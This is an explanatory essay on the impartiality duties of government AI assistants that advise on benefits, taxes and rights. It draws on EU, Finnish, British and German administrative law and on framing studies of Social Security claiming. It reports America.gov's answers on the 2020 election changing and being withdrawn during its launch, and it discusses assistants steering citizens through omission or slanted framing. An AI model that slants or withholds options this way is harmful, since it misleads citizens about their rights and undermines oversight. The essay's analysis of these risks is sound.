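# Neutrality duties for AI assistants that advise citizens on benefits, taxes and legal rights

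## What does it mean for a government assistant to steer a citizen?

A government AI assistant is a program on a public body's website or app that answers questions in ordinary language about matters such as benefits, taxes and legal rights. Officials have long answered such questions at counters and on helplines, and administrative law in many countries requires them to do so impartially. Their neutrality duty is the obligation to inform a citizen without favouring the agency's interest, a third party's interest or a policy preference that is not in the law. An assistant can fall short of this duty without saying anything false. It steers a citizen when the way it composes an answer influences the citizen's choice, whether or not anyone intended that influence.

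### One question and three answers

In an invented country, a woman gets a letter in which the benefits agency says it overpaid her housing benefit by 900 euros and wants the money back. By law, she can pay the whole sum, spread it over 24 months, or ask for a review within 30 days. A review is free and stops collection until the agency decides, which can take six months. She owes nothing if she wins and the full 900 euros if she loses. She asks the agency's assistant what she can do about the letter.

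Suppose the assistant sets out all three options evenly but tells her she has 90 days to ask for the review, when the real deadline is shorter. That is an error, meaning a statement that contradicts the law. She may plan around the wrong date and lose her chance at a review.

Or suppose it answers: "You can pay the full amount now or spread it over 24 months. You can set up either one online." Both sentences are true, but they don't mention the review, and someone who has never heard of reviews has no reason to ask about them. This is an omission, which means leaving out a lawful option, condition or right that bears on the citizen's choice.

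A third answer might be: "Most people in your position spread the payment over 24 months. It takes five minutes and settles the matter. You can also pay in full. If you want to dispute the decision, you can ask for a review within 30 days. The review is free and collection stops until it is decided, but it can take six months, and if you lose you will still owe the whole 900 euros." There is one large button below the text, labelled "Set up my payment plan".

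The paragraph is complete and accurate. Even if most people pay in instalments, that has no bearing on whether the agency calculated the amount correctly. The wording is an example of framing, which is presenting the same facts in different words or order, for instance as a gain or as a loss. The agency could have put the review first and written that she will owe nothing if she wins, which is also part of the rule. A nudge is a deliberate design that makes one choice more likely without forbidding the others or greatly changing the money or effort they require. The button is a nudge if someone put it there for that purpose. Framing can be unintentional, since a language model might word the paragraph this way even if nobody at the agency asked it to.

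Now let an examiner score the answers by checking each statement against the law.

| Answer | False statements | Lawful options mentioned | Choice it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: false deadline for the review | 1 | 3 of 3 | none |
| Incomplete: no mention of the review | 0 | 2 of 3 | repayment |
| Tilted: review presented as a risk | 0 | 3 of 3 | instalments |

An accuracy score depends only on the first column of figures, so the incomplete answer and the tilted answer both get perfect scores. Option coverage, which also counts the options, detects the missing review but gives the tilted answer the same mark as an even-handed one. The categories also overlap in practice, since most readers will miss an option that appears in the last line of a long reply.

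Real evaluations have the same gap. The Government Digital Service (GDS) is the British unit that builds the assistant GOV.UK Chat. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria: groundedness (answers strictly follow the official text); relevance and answer rate; factual accuracy; factual completeness; reliability; and reputational safety (covering inappropriate or inaccurate output). Checking for completeness should catch the missing review if the official text mentions it, and a grossly slanted reply might fail on reputational safety. But no criterion deals with neutrality as such, and an answer that reproduces a slant in the official guidance would score well for groundedness.

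### Prepared answers and composed answers

Where a slant can enter depends on how the tool produces its text. A rule-based chatbot selects from answers that officials wrote and checked in advance. Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, runs one in Finnish and Swedish on its website and in its online customer service. A team of specialists writes all the answers, and the AI only matches each question to one of them. It learns to do this from example questions, so customers can get a prepared answer even when they use words nobody foresaw. The match may be wrong, but if an answer is slanted, a person at Kela wrote it that way, and an auditor with access to all the answers could read every one.

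A generative assistant uses a language model to write a new answer to each question instead of choosing from prewritten ones, so two people who describe the same overpayment in different words may receive different answers. To tie the model to official text, developers use retrieval, which fetches passages from a chosen set of documents so that the model can base its answer on them.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has described how GOV.UK Chat works. Before a question arrives, the software filters the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website, to favour authoritative and current pages, and splits the pages into sections that keep their headings. A filter blocks inappropriate questions, and a language model sorts the rest into types such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer. For the last type, the software finds the closest sections by searching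 for meaning rather than exact wording. It then ranks some kinds of document higher, using weights that GDS staff drew up after reviewing every document type on the site. The model receives the resulting passages with instructions to rely only on them and to cite them. If the guidance holds only part of an answer, the assistant gives a partial one. A final filter checks the text before the user gets it.

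Retrieval makes invented facts less likely, but it also determines what information the model is given. If the search returns the page on repayment plans but misses the page on reviews, the model can follow its instructions exactly and still not tell the citizen about reviews.

### Information and advice

Governments tend to say that these tools give information, not advice. GOV.UK Chat, for example, "does not attempt to provide advice", according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). A tool gives information when it states a rule that applies to anybody, such as that a claimant may ask for a review within 30 days. It gives advice when it applies the rule to one person's facts or recommends a course of action, for example by telling the woman with the letter that her payslips contradict the agency's figures and that she should ask for a review.

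People often ask questions that cross that line between information and personal advice, and governments can blur it too when they advertise their assistants. The British government's launch statement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), includes "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" among its sample questions for GOV.UK Chat. Pension Credit is a top-up for pensioners on low incomes. Explaining the benefit only requires information, but saying whether a pensioner would get it requires a judgement on their circumstances. To deal with this, the government has the assistant point to separate tools, such as a benefits eligibility checker, which do the personal calculation outside the chat.

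America.gov, the American federal assistant, comes closer to steering. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's invitation to be specific, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances". Axios, the news outlet Scribner writes for, tried one of the site's suggested questions, "How can I invest in my child's future?" The reply first said that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice. It then listed some methods families typically use, including Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children. One reply is not evidence of bias, and a government site has good reason to mention a government scheme. Still, a short list of options influences a parent whether or not a disclaimer appears above it. The reply in the invented case also gave only information, but it left out the review.

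### Who runs such tools, and who uses them

GOV.UK Chat is the best documented of the current generative assistants. Work on it began in 2023. It first used the technology behind ChatGPT and now uses Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). It draws on some 80,000 pages of official guidance. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, on subjects from tax to benefits to visas (Government Digital Service (GDS), *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). GDS then opened it to users of the government's mobile app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, GDS had counted more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions, with the strongest demand for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. According to Trendall, 563,000 people had registered for the app by then,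 but they must opt in to use the assistant.

The United States started later, with a larger plan. President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing, operates the site, and a White House design team built it on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People can use it without an account. Its slogan, which Scribner quotes, is that it turns "29,000 websites into one". It answers questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, according to Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026), and from 2027 it is also to accept forms, applications and renewals. It also helps people compare plans under Medicare, health insurance mainly for those aged 65 and over, where the order and wording of the options matter a good deal. Trump signed an executive order requiring all agencies to integrate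 their websites with it, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026), so America.gov may become the first place where many Americans encounter a federal rule.

Other governments are moving in smaller steps. In late 2025 the Finnish Tax Administration began piloting a voice bot that takes orders for simple tax cards, which set how much tax comes off a wage or pension. Its director general, Saku Airosmaa, said in Yrittäjät's *How the Tax Administration and PRH use AI* (2026) that a voice bot for general advice should follow within the year, with the same content as the agency's website. Singapore was testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026, and the agencies in charge said it would not replace helplines or officers (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026).

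Many people skip the government's tool and ask a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. It is hard to establish how many do so for benefits or tax. The Government Digital Service cites figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 75% of online adults at least sometimes read the AI summaries above search results. Those figures cover every subject, so they indicate only how many people have such a tool within reach. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) offers less direct evidence, reporting that proposed changes to the British tax authority's information powers could cover tax calculations that AI tools produce.

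A general-purpose assistant is run by a company, not a public body. The company has commercial interests, but it does not pay benefits, collect taxes or owe the public the impartiality that an official owes. A government may well use the same model, but the government is then responsible for the replies.

### Why the setting is special

The agency that advises a citizen on a debt or benefit is often the one that is owed the debt or pays the benefit. When the woman in the invented case gives up her review, the agency keeps 900 euros that it might have had to write off. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* acknowledges that pensioners often fail to claim support because they do not know about it or find the process daunting, and each unclaimed pound stays in the budget. The same statement promotes GOV.UK Chat as a way to get more people to claim, and GDS, which builds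 the tool, does not pay the benefits, so these savings should not be read as a motive.

Governments are more open about their interest in saving staff time. Some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the government cites research suggesting that the assistant could handle up to half of callers' questions. Airosmaa spoke to Yrittäjät of "major efficiency gains". Answers that end an enquiry quickly save staff time, and they have less room for options that lead to more work.

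The citizen is badly placed to notice steering because she does not know the rules, which is why she asks. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that on first use, the chatbot reminds people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers against the linked sources. This protects her well against a false deadline, which she can catch by opening the link. It helps much less when the answer leaves out the option of a review, because she would have to look for something she has never heard of, perhaps on a page the answer does not link to. Checking may even make a slanted answer more persuasive, because she finds that each sentence is true and trusts the whole answer more.

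The remaining difference from a human adviser is how many people a slant can reach. At a benefits office, one official may be curt about reviews while a colleague explains them at length, so one official's slant reaches only that official's callers. An assistant answers everyone using the same instructions and search settings. The Government Digital Service rules out ad hoc fixes for particular questions, since any change to GOV.UK Chat has to work across all its topics.

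America.gov showed how quickly such a change can happen, though the subject was elections rather than benefits. At first it answered that federal sources did not show fraud on a scale that changed the result of the 2020 presidential election. The replies began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, and the site declined to answer the same question because it was political, according to Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. The next day it was still contradicting Trump's claims about inflation. It was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Someone who first asked about the election that day could not tell from the reply alone that the earliest visitors had received a fuller one.

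## What does administrative law require of an official who gives advice?

Few statutes contain the whole neutrality duty, so lawyers piece it together from older rules. Officials must be impartial and objective, treat people in the same situation alike, and use their powers only for the purposes set by law. In many countries they must also advise the public. How much they must tell someone who has not asked varies widely. In the invented case, this can determine whether an official may keep quiet about the review.

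### The European norms

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is legally binding, gives everyone the right to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. It also gives them the right to be heard before a measure is taken against them, to see their own file and to receive reasons for a decision. But the article binds only the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, not member states, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *YS and Others* (2014). Those EU bodies pay few benefits and collect few taxes from ordinary people. However, the court also treats good administration as a general principle of EU law, which national authorities must respect when they apply EU rules, for example when they calculate the pension of someone who has worked in two member states. Neither the article nor the principle covers a dispute over a purely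 national housing benefit.

*The European Code of Good Administrative Behaviour* sets out the norms more fully. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, drafted it, and the European Parliament approved it on 6 September 2001 (European Ombudsman, *Code of Good Administrative Behaviour*, 2005, introduction). Like Article 41, it covers only EU institutions and their staff. Anyone who thinks an official has broken it can complain to the Ombudsman.

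Article 8 of the Code requires officials to be impartial and independent. They may not give anyone preferential treatment "on any grounds whatsoever", or let personal, family or national interest or political pressure guide their conduct. Article 5 requires them to treat people in the same situation similarly, unless objective features of the case justify a difference. Under Article 7, they may use their powers only for the purposes for which the law gave them those powers. Under Article 9, when making a decision, officials must consider the relevant factors, give each "its proper weight" and exclude anything irrelevant.

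Three more articles deal with advice. Officials must, where necessary, advise the public on how to pursue a matter within their remit (Article 10). They must answer questions "as completely and accurately as possible", whether by letter, telephone or e-mail (Article 12). The information they give must be clear and understandable (Article 22). An EU official who gave a false deadline, or who answered a general question about a citizen's options without mentioning the review, would have trouble defending the reply under Article 12.

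National administrations have a counterpart in Recommendation CM/Rec(2007)7 of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states. Under its attached model code, authorities should act objectively, consider only relevant matters, avoid bias and ensure that their officials work impartially whatever their personal beliefs and interests. Its provisions on equal treatment and the purpose of powers closely resemble those in the Ombudsman's code. The recommendation is not binding, and each government decides how much of it to put into national law.

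### Finland's statute and Britain's staff code

Finland's Administrative Procedure Act of 2003 is binding and sets out the main norms in three short sections. Section 6 requires authorities to treat their customers equally and to use their powers only for purposes the law accepts. Their actions must be impartial and proportionate to the aim, and must protect people's legally justified expectations. Under section 7, which Finnish lawyers call the service principle, authorities should, if possible, organise their work so that people get appropriate service and the authority can do its job productively. Section 8 requires them to give free advice on dealing with an administrative matter, as far as the person needs it and within the authority's competence. They must also answer questions about using their services and, when a matter belongs to another authority, try to direct people there.

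These duties also apply to online services. The European Network of Ombudsmen's *Measures to improve digital services in the Tax Administration* (2025) describes how Finland's Deputy-Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, applied the service principle to the tax authority's online channels. MyTax was in practice the only secure channel, but customers could not use it to send a question about their taxes. Sakslin found that the e-services fell short of both the law on digital services and good governance, and asked the authority to report on its response by 29 January 2026. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), which proposes changes to the rules on automated advice, explains that those rules create no separate duty to advise. A Finnish chatbot's advice therefore rests on duties in other laws, such as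 the one in section 8.

In Britain, these norms are part of officials' terms of employment. The Civil Service Code, which a 2010 Act requires the government to publish, sets out four values: integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Civil servants must base information and advice on the evidence and "accurately present the options and facts". They must not ignore inconvenient facts or relevant considerations when they give advice or make decisions, and they must not unjustifiably favour particular individuals or interests. This wording covers tilted answers better than most of the European texts do, because it applies to how an adviser presents the options as well as whether the adviser mentions them.

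The British code is weaker in other ways. It binds civil servants, including those in the tax authority and the benefits department, but not the local council employees who handle much of the country's housing benefit. A civil servant who sees a breach can report it to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, but a member of the public cannot. The code also governs only how officials give advice, and does not give anyone a right to receive it.

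### How much must an adviser volunteer?

Finland's duty to advise is mainly procedural. An official has to explain how to ask for a review, where to send the request and by when. Section 8 does not require the official to work out whether the review would succeed or which option would suit the person best. The official must judge what advice the person needs, so the duty includes some help the person did not ask for, but that help still concerns how to deal with the matter. Article 10 of the European Code has much the same scope.

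German law requires a good deal more. Section 14 of Book I of the Social Code, unchanged since it came into force in 1976, entitles everyone to advice about their rights and duties under the whole code, from unemployment benefit to pensions. The government's 1973 bill described this as comprehensive advice on every social law question that matters to the citizen now or may matter later, according to *Die sozialrechtlichen Beratungsleistungen im Überblick* (2024), an overview by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Separate sections of the code cover informing the general public and giving simple replies to questions, which at least name the responsible agency. Advice under section 14 must address the legal and factual questions of the person's own case and help to resolve them.

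Saying that a government chatbot gives only information, not advice, therefore helps a German agency less than it may help agencies elsewhere. The agency can limit the chatbot to general information, but the citizen still has a right to advice, so someone else at the agency has to provide it.

*Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (2021), an earlier paper from the same service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, sets out the standard for the advice. It must be correct, unambiguous and comprehensive, so that people can make sensible arrangements in their own interests. It must also be in language that people with no experience of the law can easily understand. A leaflet alone is usually not enough. The right to advice does not depend on nationality or on an existing claim, though an agency may turn away a young person who wants advice on an old-age pension that is decades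 away.

Citizens normally have to ask for advice. Officials should not press it on people against or without their will, according to a legal commentary published by Haufe. But the Federal Social Court, Germany's highest court for social security disputes, has long held that an agency must sometimes give advice unasked. A case must generally be open, and an option must be clearly apparent and so obviously useful that any sensible person in the citizen's position would presumably take it. Signs that a citizen needs advice include behaviour that shows they do not know their options, and a legal position so complicated that the need is obvious. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2019), Germany's federal employment agency, instructs its staff that registering as unemployed or applying for a benefit is enough to start this duty, which then holds at every stage of the procedure.

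The research service cites two cases that illustrate what the court means. In one, from 1985, a pension insurer had failed to point out that a new application was necessary to get child benefit again. In the other, from 1996, an employment office had ended a person's benefit without mentioning that back payments into the pension scheme might preserve pension rights. Neither body had said anything false, but in both cases someone stood to lose a right by not taking a step that an official could easily have mentioned.

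The duty also has limits. Agencies need not secure the best possible result for everyone or search old files for people who might benefit from advice. They must advise on another agency's field only when it is closely connected to their own. The court rejected a claim from a woman whose accident insurer had told her about its own survivor's pension but not about the one from the statutory pension scheme (Bundessozialgericht (2010)).

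### The German ruling of 2018

The Federal Court of Justice, which hears claims for damages against public authorities, applied these principles on 2 August 2018 in case III ZR 466/16. *Reha-Info* (2018), a newsletter of BAR, the federal association of rehabilitation agencies, summarises the facts. In 2004 the mother and legal guardian of a man with a severe mental disability applied to the welfare office for basic income support for him. The office paid it until 2011. Nobody told her that he might also qualify for a pension for people who cannot work, which was higher.

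According to the trade press article *Beratungspflicht des Sozialamts bei erkennbarem Beratungsbedarf* (2018), she found out from a new caseworker. The pension insurer approved her application and established that her son had met the conditions since 10 November 2004. He sued for the difference between what he had received and what the pension would have paid. The regional court in Dresden found for him, but the higher regional court reversed the decision.

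The Federal Court of Justice set the reversal aside. It reasoned that the social security system has become so complicated that it can function only if agencies give comprehensive advice. They must therefore look beyond the citizen's question and consider whether there is reason to point out other options, advantages or drawbacks. In this case the welfare office could see, without further enquiries, that the family urgently needed advice about a pension. It did not have to examine the pension claim, but it should at least have suggested that the mother talk to the pension insurer. The court found a breach of duty but left the final outcome open, sending the case back to a different panel in Dresden for a new hearing.

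The court found a breach even though a desire to save money could not explain the welfare office's silence about the pension. In Germany, other entitlements take priority over basic income support, so the office had spent seven years paying a benefit that a pension would have replaced. This is the more useful precedent for cases where an assistant omits an option without anyone having decided that it should, because a citizen need not prove that the agency wanted to hide the option.

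It is much less clear how many other families had missed the same pension. Berlin's city government, answering a written question from a member of the city's parliament (Topaç, 2018, *Welche Konsequenzen ergeben sich aus dem BGH Urteil*), said that 38,917 people in Berlin were receiving basic support because they could not work. At that point, the government had only the court's press release. It considered the case unusual and saw no reason yet for a large check of past files, but it promised to remind the responsible offices of the need for competent advice.

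American practice includes a narrower but very concrete duty. Under the operating manual of the Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, staff must explain the advantages and disadvantages of filing a claim so that the person can make an informed choice. Someone who claims a retirement pension early, for instance, gets money sooner but a smaller amount each month. This is an internal instruction, and auditors have found that staff do not always follow it. Of all these rules, it still comes closest to describing a balanced answer, because an adviser who mentions only the advantages has not complied.

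| Source of the duty | Who must follow it | What advice must cover | Options nobody asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Code | EU officials | How to pursue a matter; complete and accurate replies | Where necessary, on procedure |
| Finland, section 8 | Public authorities | How to deal with a matter and use services | As needed, on procedure |
| UK Civil Service Code | Civil servants | Options and facts, when they advise | No general duty |
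| US Social Security manual | Agency staff | Advantages and disadvantages of filing | Yes, about filing |
| Germany, section 14 | Social security agencies | Rights and duties in the person's own case | Yes, if plainly useful |

### Impartial advice and the agency's budget

Under the texts, officials can remain impartial while actively helping citizens with their choices. The European Code requires officials to be both impartial and "as helpful as possible". German courts expect an agency to promote the citizen's interests actively, at least when an option is obviously worth taking. An official who doesn't mention the review to the woman with the overpayment letter steers her as surely as one who argues against it.

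Impartiality restricts the reasons for which an official may recommend something. An official may tell a citizen that a review looks worthwhile because her payslips contradict the agency's figures, since that reason comes from her case and the law. But impartiality rules out recommending instalments on the ground that they close the file sooner, since that reason serves the agency and has no bearing on whether she owes the money.

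The rules on the purpose of powers also suggest that an agency may not withhold advice to save money. The legislature lets an agency run an advice service so that people can use their rights. An agency that leaves out the review to keep 900 euros is using the service for another purpose, which Finland's section 6, Article 7 of the European Code and the Council of Europe's recommendation all forbid in general terms. German law is more specific. Section 17 of Book I obliges agencies to see that everyone receives the benefits due to them fully and quickly, and the Federal Court of Justice relied on that section in 2018. None of these provisions names the agency's budget as a forbidden reason, so this conclusion is an inference from their wording. It is fairly safe, because a legislature that creates a right to a review is unlikely to want people to be unaware of it.

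Budgets may still limit how much advice an agency gives. Finland's service principle applies only "if possible" and takes account of the authority's productivity. The European Commission's code for its own staff (2000) rules out administrative or budgetary burdens out of proportion to the expected benefit. An agency can therefore decide that it cannot afford hour-long consultations, or that its chatbot should keep replies short, but it must not fill those short replies with the options that cost the agency least.

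Officials must also treat people who seek advice equally, a requirement that is easy to overlook with software. Two people with the same overpayment should hear about the same options even if one writes fluently and the other does not. In Germany, an agency that breaches the constitution by treating people who need advice unequally can owe them a remedy for that reason alone, according to a court headnote published by DGUV, the umbrella body of the country's accident insurers. However, an assistant can treat everyone equally and still steer them, for example by nudging them all towards instalments in the same words.

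### Do the rules cover advice or only decisions?

An agency's lawyer could object that this applies the impartiality rules too broadly. On this view, lawmakers wrote them to stop officials from granting a permit to a cousin or refusing one to a political opponent. A helpline worker who explains three options makes no such decision, so the rules cover that worker only by extension.

Parts of the texts fit this reading. The specific rights listed in Article 41 of the Charter (to a hearing, access to the file and reasons) mostly concern decisions. Article 9 of the European Code, on objectivity, begins "When taking decisions". Article 8 bars officials from taking part in a decision in which they or their close family have a financial interest, which is the sort of abuse the lawyer has in mind.

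The objection fails as a general account of these rules, because most of their wording goes against it. Article 3 of the European Code extends its principles to "all relations" with the public. Article 5 requires equal treatment "in dealing with requests from the public and in taking decisions", so it covers both as separate activities. The general duty of impartiality in Article 8 is not limited to particular activities, nor is the duty in Article 11 to act impartially, fairly and reasonably. The European Commission's staff must "always act objectively and impartially". Finland's section 6 applies to an authority's actions in general. Britain's code mentions both advice and decisions, and its reference to information and advice "including advice to ministers" shows that it also covers advice to others.

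Administrative law still offers some protection against a slanted answer, such as a reply that mentions the option of a review last and makes it sound like a gamble. The requirement to give each factor its proper weight would best fit this case, but in the European Code it applies only to decisions. A citizen would have to rely on the broader duty of impartiality instead, and none of the European or Finnish provisions indicates when the order or tone of a truthful answer breaches that duty. The Commission's code has a further weakness, because it requires staff to act independently "within the framework of the policy fixed by the Commission". This helps against a slant that an individual official introduces, but less against one that comes from the Commission's own policy.

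Courts may not settle the point soon. In a review of digital administration for the Nordic Council of Ministers, researchers from seven Nordic and Baltic countries found that courts played little part in overseeing it. They also found that ombudsmen in the Nordic countries seemed to be taking the lead, working from general norms of good administration. Ombudsmen can criticise a slanted answer without first deciding whether it counts as a decision.

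### One question under looser and stricter law

Suppose the woman in the invented country asks the agency what she can do about the letter, and the payslips already in her file plainly contradict the agency's figures. She would be entitled to hear about the review under both a looser system, modelled on Finland's, and a stricter one, modelled on Germany's. If she asked only how to set up instalments, the looser system might let the agency answer just that, provided the answer did not suggest she had no other choice. Under the stricter system, the agency would have to mention the review unprompted, because it has an open case and the file shows that a review is obviously worth requesting. An assistant given only her question would not have the payslips, so the agency would need to connect it to the file or pass her to someone who can read it.

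For her original question, a neutral answer under the looser system must contain:

- all three options, because asking for a review is itself a step in the procedure;
- how to take each step, with the correct 30-day deadline for the review;
- the right office to contact, if another authority handles part of the matter;
- an even-handed presentation, with no push towards repayment for the agency's benefit.

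The stricter system adds:

- what each option would mean for her, including how long a review can take, how it affects collection and what she would owe after winning or losing it;
- the conflict between her payslips and the agency's figures, and the reason it gives her to ask for a review;
- a pointer to any other benefit for which her file plainly suggests she may qualify, or to the office that can advise her on it.

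## How much can framing or omission by an agency cost a citizen?

The duty to advise impartially matters largely because the way an official presents a choice can change what people choose. Researchers and auditors have measured the effects of framing and omission at two American agencies, the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. None of these cases involved AI. The agencies gave advice through staff, forms and letters, and researchers tested some of the wording in online surveys. The figures therefore show how much framing and omission can affect people, but not how often AI assistants slant their wording or leave out information.

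### One pension, three explanations

An American worker can start drawing a Social Security pension at any age from 62 to 70. Each month of waiting raises the monthly payment for life, and someone who starts at 70 gets 76% more a month, after inflation, than if he had started at 62. The increases are meant to give a person with an ordinary lifespan about the same total whenever he starts.

Suppose a man can have 750 dollars a month from 62 or 1,000 dollars a month from 66. If he waits, he goes without 48 payments of 750 dollars, or 36,000 dollars in all. From 66 he gets an extra 250 dollars a month, which is 3,000 dollars a year, so he needs 12 years to recover the 36,000. He will then be 78, which is his "breakeven" age. Leaving aside interest and yearly cost-of-living increases, he would collect these totals:

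| Age at death | Total if he claims at 62 (dollars) | Total if he claims at 66 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 72,000 | 48,000 |
| 78 | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| 90 | 252,000 | 288,000 |

An official could describe this choice to him truthfully in at least three ways:

- "If you wait until 66, you forfeit 36,000 dollars. You come out ahead only if you live past 78."
- "If you wait until 66, your pension will be a third higher. That is 250 dollars more every month for as long as you live."
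- "You can have 750 dollars a month from 62 or 1,000 dollars a month from 66."

The breakeven version discourages waiting by making it sound like a bet on when he will die, with a certain loss at the start. The version that describes a gain makes waiting sound like a pay rise, and it favours waiting because it omits the four years without payments. The plain version gives him the two amounts and leaves the comparison to him.

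For decades the Social Security Administration used the breakeven framing. According to Brown, Kapteyn and Mitchell (2011), in *Framing Effects and Expected Social Security Claiming Behavior*, its field offices had software that calculated breakeven dates on request. As late as 2007, a staff training manual said that a claimant who chose the later start "will forfeit" the earlier benefits. In 2008 the agency switched to showing the monthly amounts at different ages. Nothing suggests that it had wanted people to claim early. Many private financial advisers explained the choice in the same way, and the agency had no obvious way to save money through early claims, since payments even out on average across claiming ages.

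The arithmetic behind the breakeven age is correct, but it leaves out the main reason for waiting. Alicia Munnell, an economist at Boston College, explains in *"Break Even" No Way to Decide When to Claim Social Security* (2012) that a pension is insurance against living a long time, and that a breakeven calculation gives little weight to the higher income someone receives after the breakeven date. A married couple aged 65 and 63 in average health have an even chance that at least one will reach 91. The survivor keeps the larger of their two pensions, so a decision one spouse makes at 62 can determine what the other lives on decades later.

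That does not make waiting right for everyone. A man who is seriously ill, or who has no savings and can no longer work, may have good reason to claim at 62. The agency's present wording may not be neutral either. *Three Little Words*, a later study, tests new names for the claiming ages, on the premise that the current ones implicitly discourage delay. A phrase like "full retirement age" could suggest that there is nothing to gain by waiting longer.

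### How much the wording changed people's plans

Brown and his colleagues used a grant from the Social Security Administration itself to test the old explanation against the new one. They drew participants from an online panel of American households run by RAND, a research organisation. The first round included 1,437 adults who had worked for at least ten years and had not yet claimed a benefit. About six weeks before that round, the researchers had asked people on the panel when they expected to claim.

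The researchers wrote ten explanations of the same pension rules. One was neutral and one used the breakeven age. The other eight described the effect of when people claim as a gain or a loss, used the language of spending or investment, and started from age 62, 66 or 70. Each person saw six of the ten, chosen at random, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. Every explanation came with a slider that showed the monthly payment at each age from 62 to 70, so everyone had the underlying figures. People moved the slider to the age at which they expected to claim.

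People planned to claim at an average age of 66 years and 11 months after the neutral explanation, and 65 years and 8 months after the breakeven explanation. This 15-month gap was by far the largest effect in the experiment, and it was about the same when the researchers looked only at the first explanation each person saw. Part of the gap came from the starting age, which was 62 in the breakeven text and 66 in the neutral text, because people who saw a lower starting age tended to pick a lower claiming age. In the researchers' statistical model, the starting age accounts for almost 3 of the 15 to 16 months and the breakeven reasoning for about 13.

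Other changes of wording had much less effect than the argument that made waiting look like a gamble. When the text started from age 66, describing the change as a gain led people to plan on claiming two to three months later than describing it as a loss. Wording about spending and wording about investment produced similar results.

Fifteen months is a large shift for this field. Brown and colleagues compare it with an earlier finding that people who unexpectedly made $100,000 on shares retired only about two weeks sooner than planned. The comparison is loose because stopping work and claiming a pension are separate decisions.

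The breakeven explanation affected some groups more than others. It moved women's plans about six months further than men's, and the plans of people with credit card debt about four and a half months further than those of people without it. It also had a stronger effect on people expecting small pensions. The gap between the effects of the two explanations shrank by about eight months for every extra 1,000 dollars of expected monthly pension. Greater financial knowledge seemed to protect people somewhat, but that result was not statistically significant. An agency that gives everyone the same slanted text can therefore do the most harm to people with the least money to spare.

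A slanted explanation may also be hard to undo. Alliance for Lifetime Income's *The Significance of Choice Architecture in Social Security Benefit Claiming Decisions* (2022), from an institute with links to the pensions industry, summarises the revised version of the study, published in 2016. About a third of the framing suggestions still affected people's later answers, after they had read other explanations, though whatever they were reading at the time had a much larger effect. Still, workers who had heard the breakeven argument for years would probably not have forgotten it as soon as the agency dropped it.

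### From plans to money

The experiment measured people's intentions, which only roughly predict behaviour. In a separate long-running survey of older Americans, the correlation between people's predictions about claiming and whether they were later receiving benefits ranged from 0.46 to a little over 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Before reading any of the explanations, people on the RAND panel expected on average to claim after turning 65. Yet about half of eligible workers claimed at 62, according to *Does Framing Affect Social Security Claiming?* (2011), a summary by NBER, the American economics institute that published the original paper. The panel left out anyone who had already claimed, which explains some of the difference, but people probably also claim earlier than they plan to. Brown and his colleagues proposed testing the wording on real claims, which the agency could do through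 its online application.

If people did act on their plans, the pension rules of the time give an idea of the cost. Someone entitled to 1,000 dollars a month at 66 would get about 978 dollars a month if she claimed at 65 years and 8 months, and about 1,074 if she claimed at 66 years and 11 months. The breakeven explanation would cost her 96 dollars a month for life, in exchange for 15 more months of payments worth about 14,700 dollars. She would be better off overall if she died before about 80, and after that about 1,150 dollars worse off for each further year she lived.

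The wording did harm by pushing people towards claiming early regardless of their health, savings or family, and those who lived longest on small pensions had the most to lose. Multiplying 96 dollars by the number of American pensioners would not give the total loss, because many of them would have gained from claiming early.

Order alone can have a similar effect, even when people see every argument on both sides. The Alliance for Lifetime Income also describes an experiment that Eric Johnson and three colleagues published in 2016 with 451 people aged 45 to 65. Everyone read how the monthly payment changes with age. Two of the groups then read eight reasons to claim later and eight reasons to claim early, and said which they would consider. These groups differed only in which list came first. People who began with the reasons for waiting planned to claim 18 months later than those who began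 with the reasons for claiming early.

People who saw the reasons for claiming early first gave the same answers as a control group that saw no lists. Perhaps people already think of those reasons first, so a list in that order changes nothing. Another group started with the answer set to age 70 but could change it. They planned to claim nearly 11 months earlier than people who saw the reasons for waiting first, so the order of the arguments had more influence here than a default.

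This is the closest measured parallel to the slanted answer about the overpayment letter, in which every option appears but the review comes last. But the order of the lists made no significant difference in a second survey, in which 479 people first filled in a calculator that estimated how long they would live. The researchers suspect that the calculator worked as an informal checklist. If so, having people think about their own situation before they read a slanted explanation might be a simple way to protect them from it, although a single survey is not enough to establish that.

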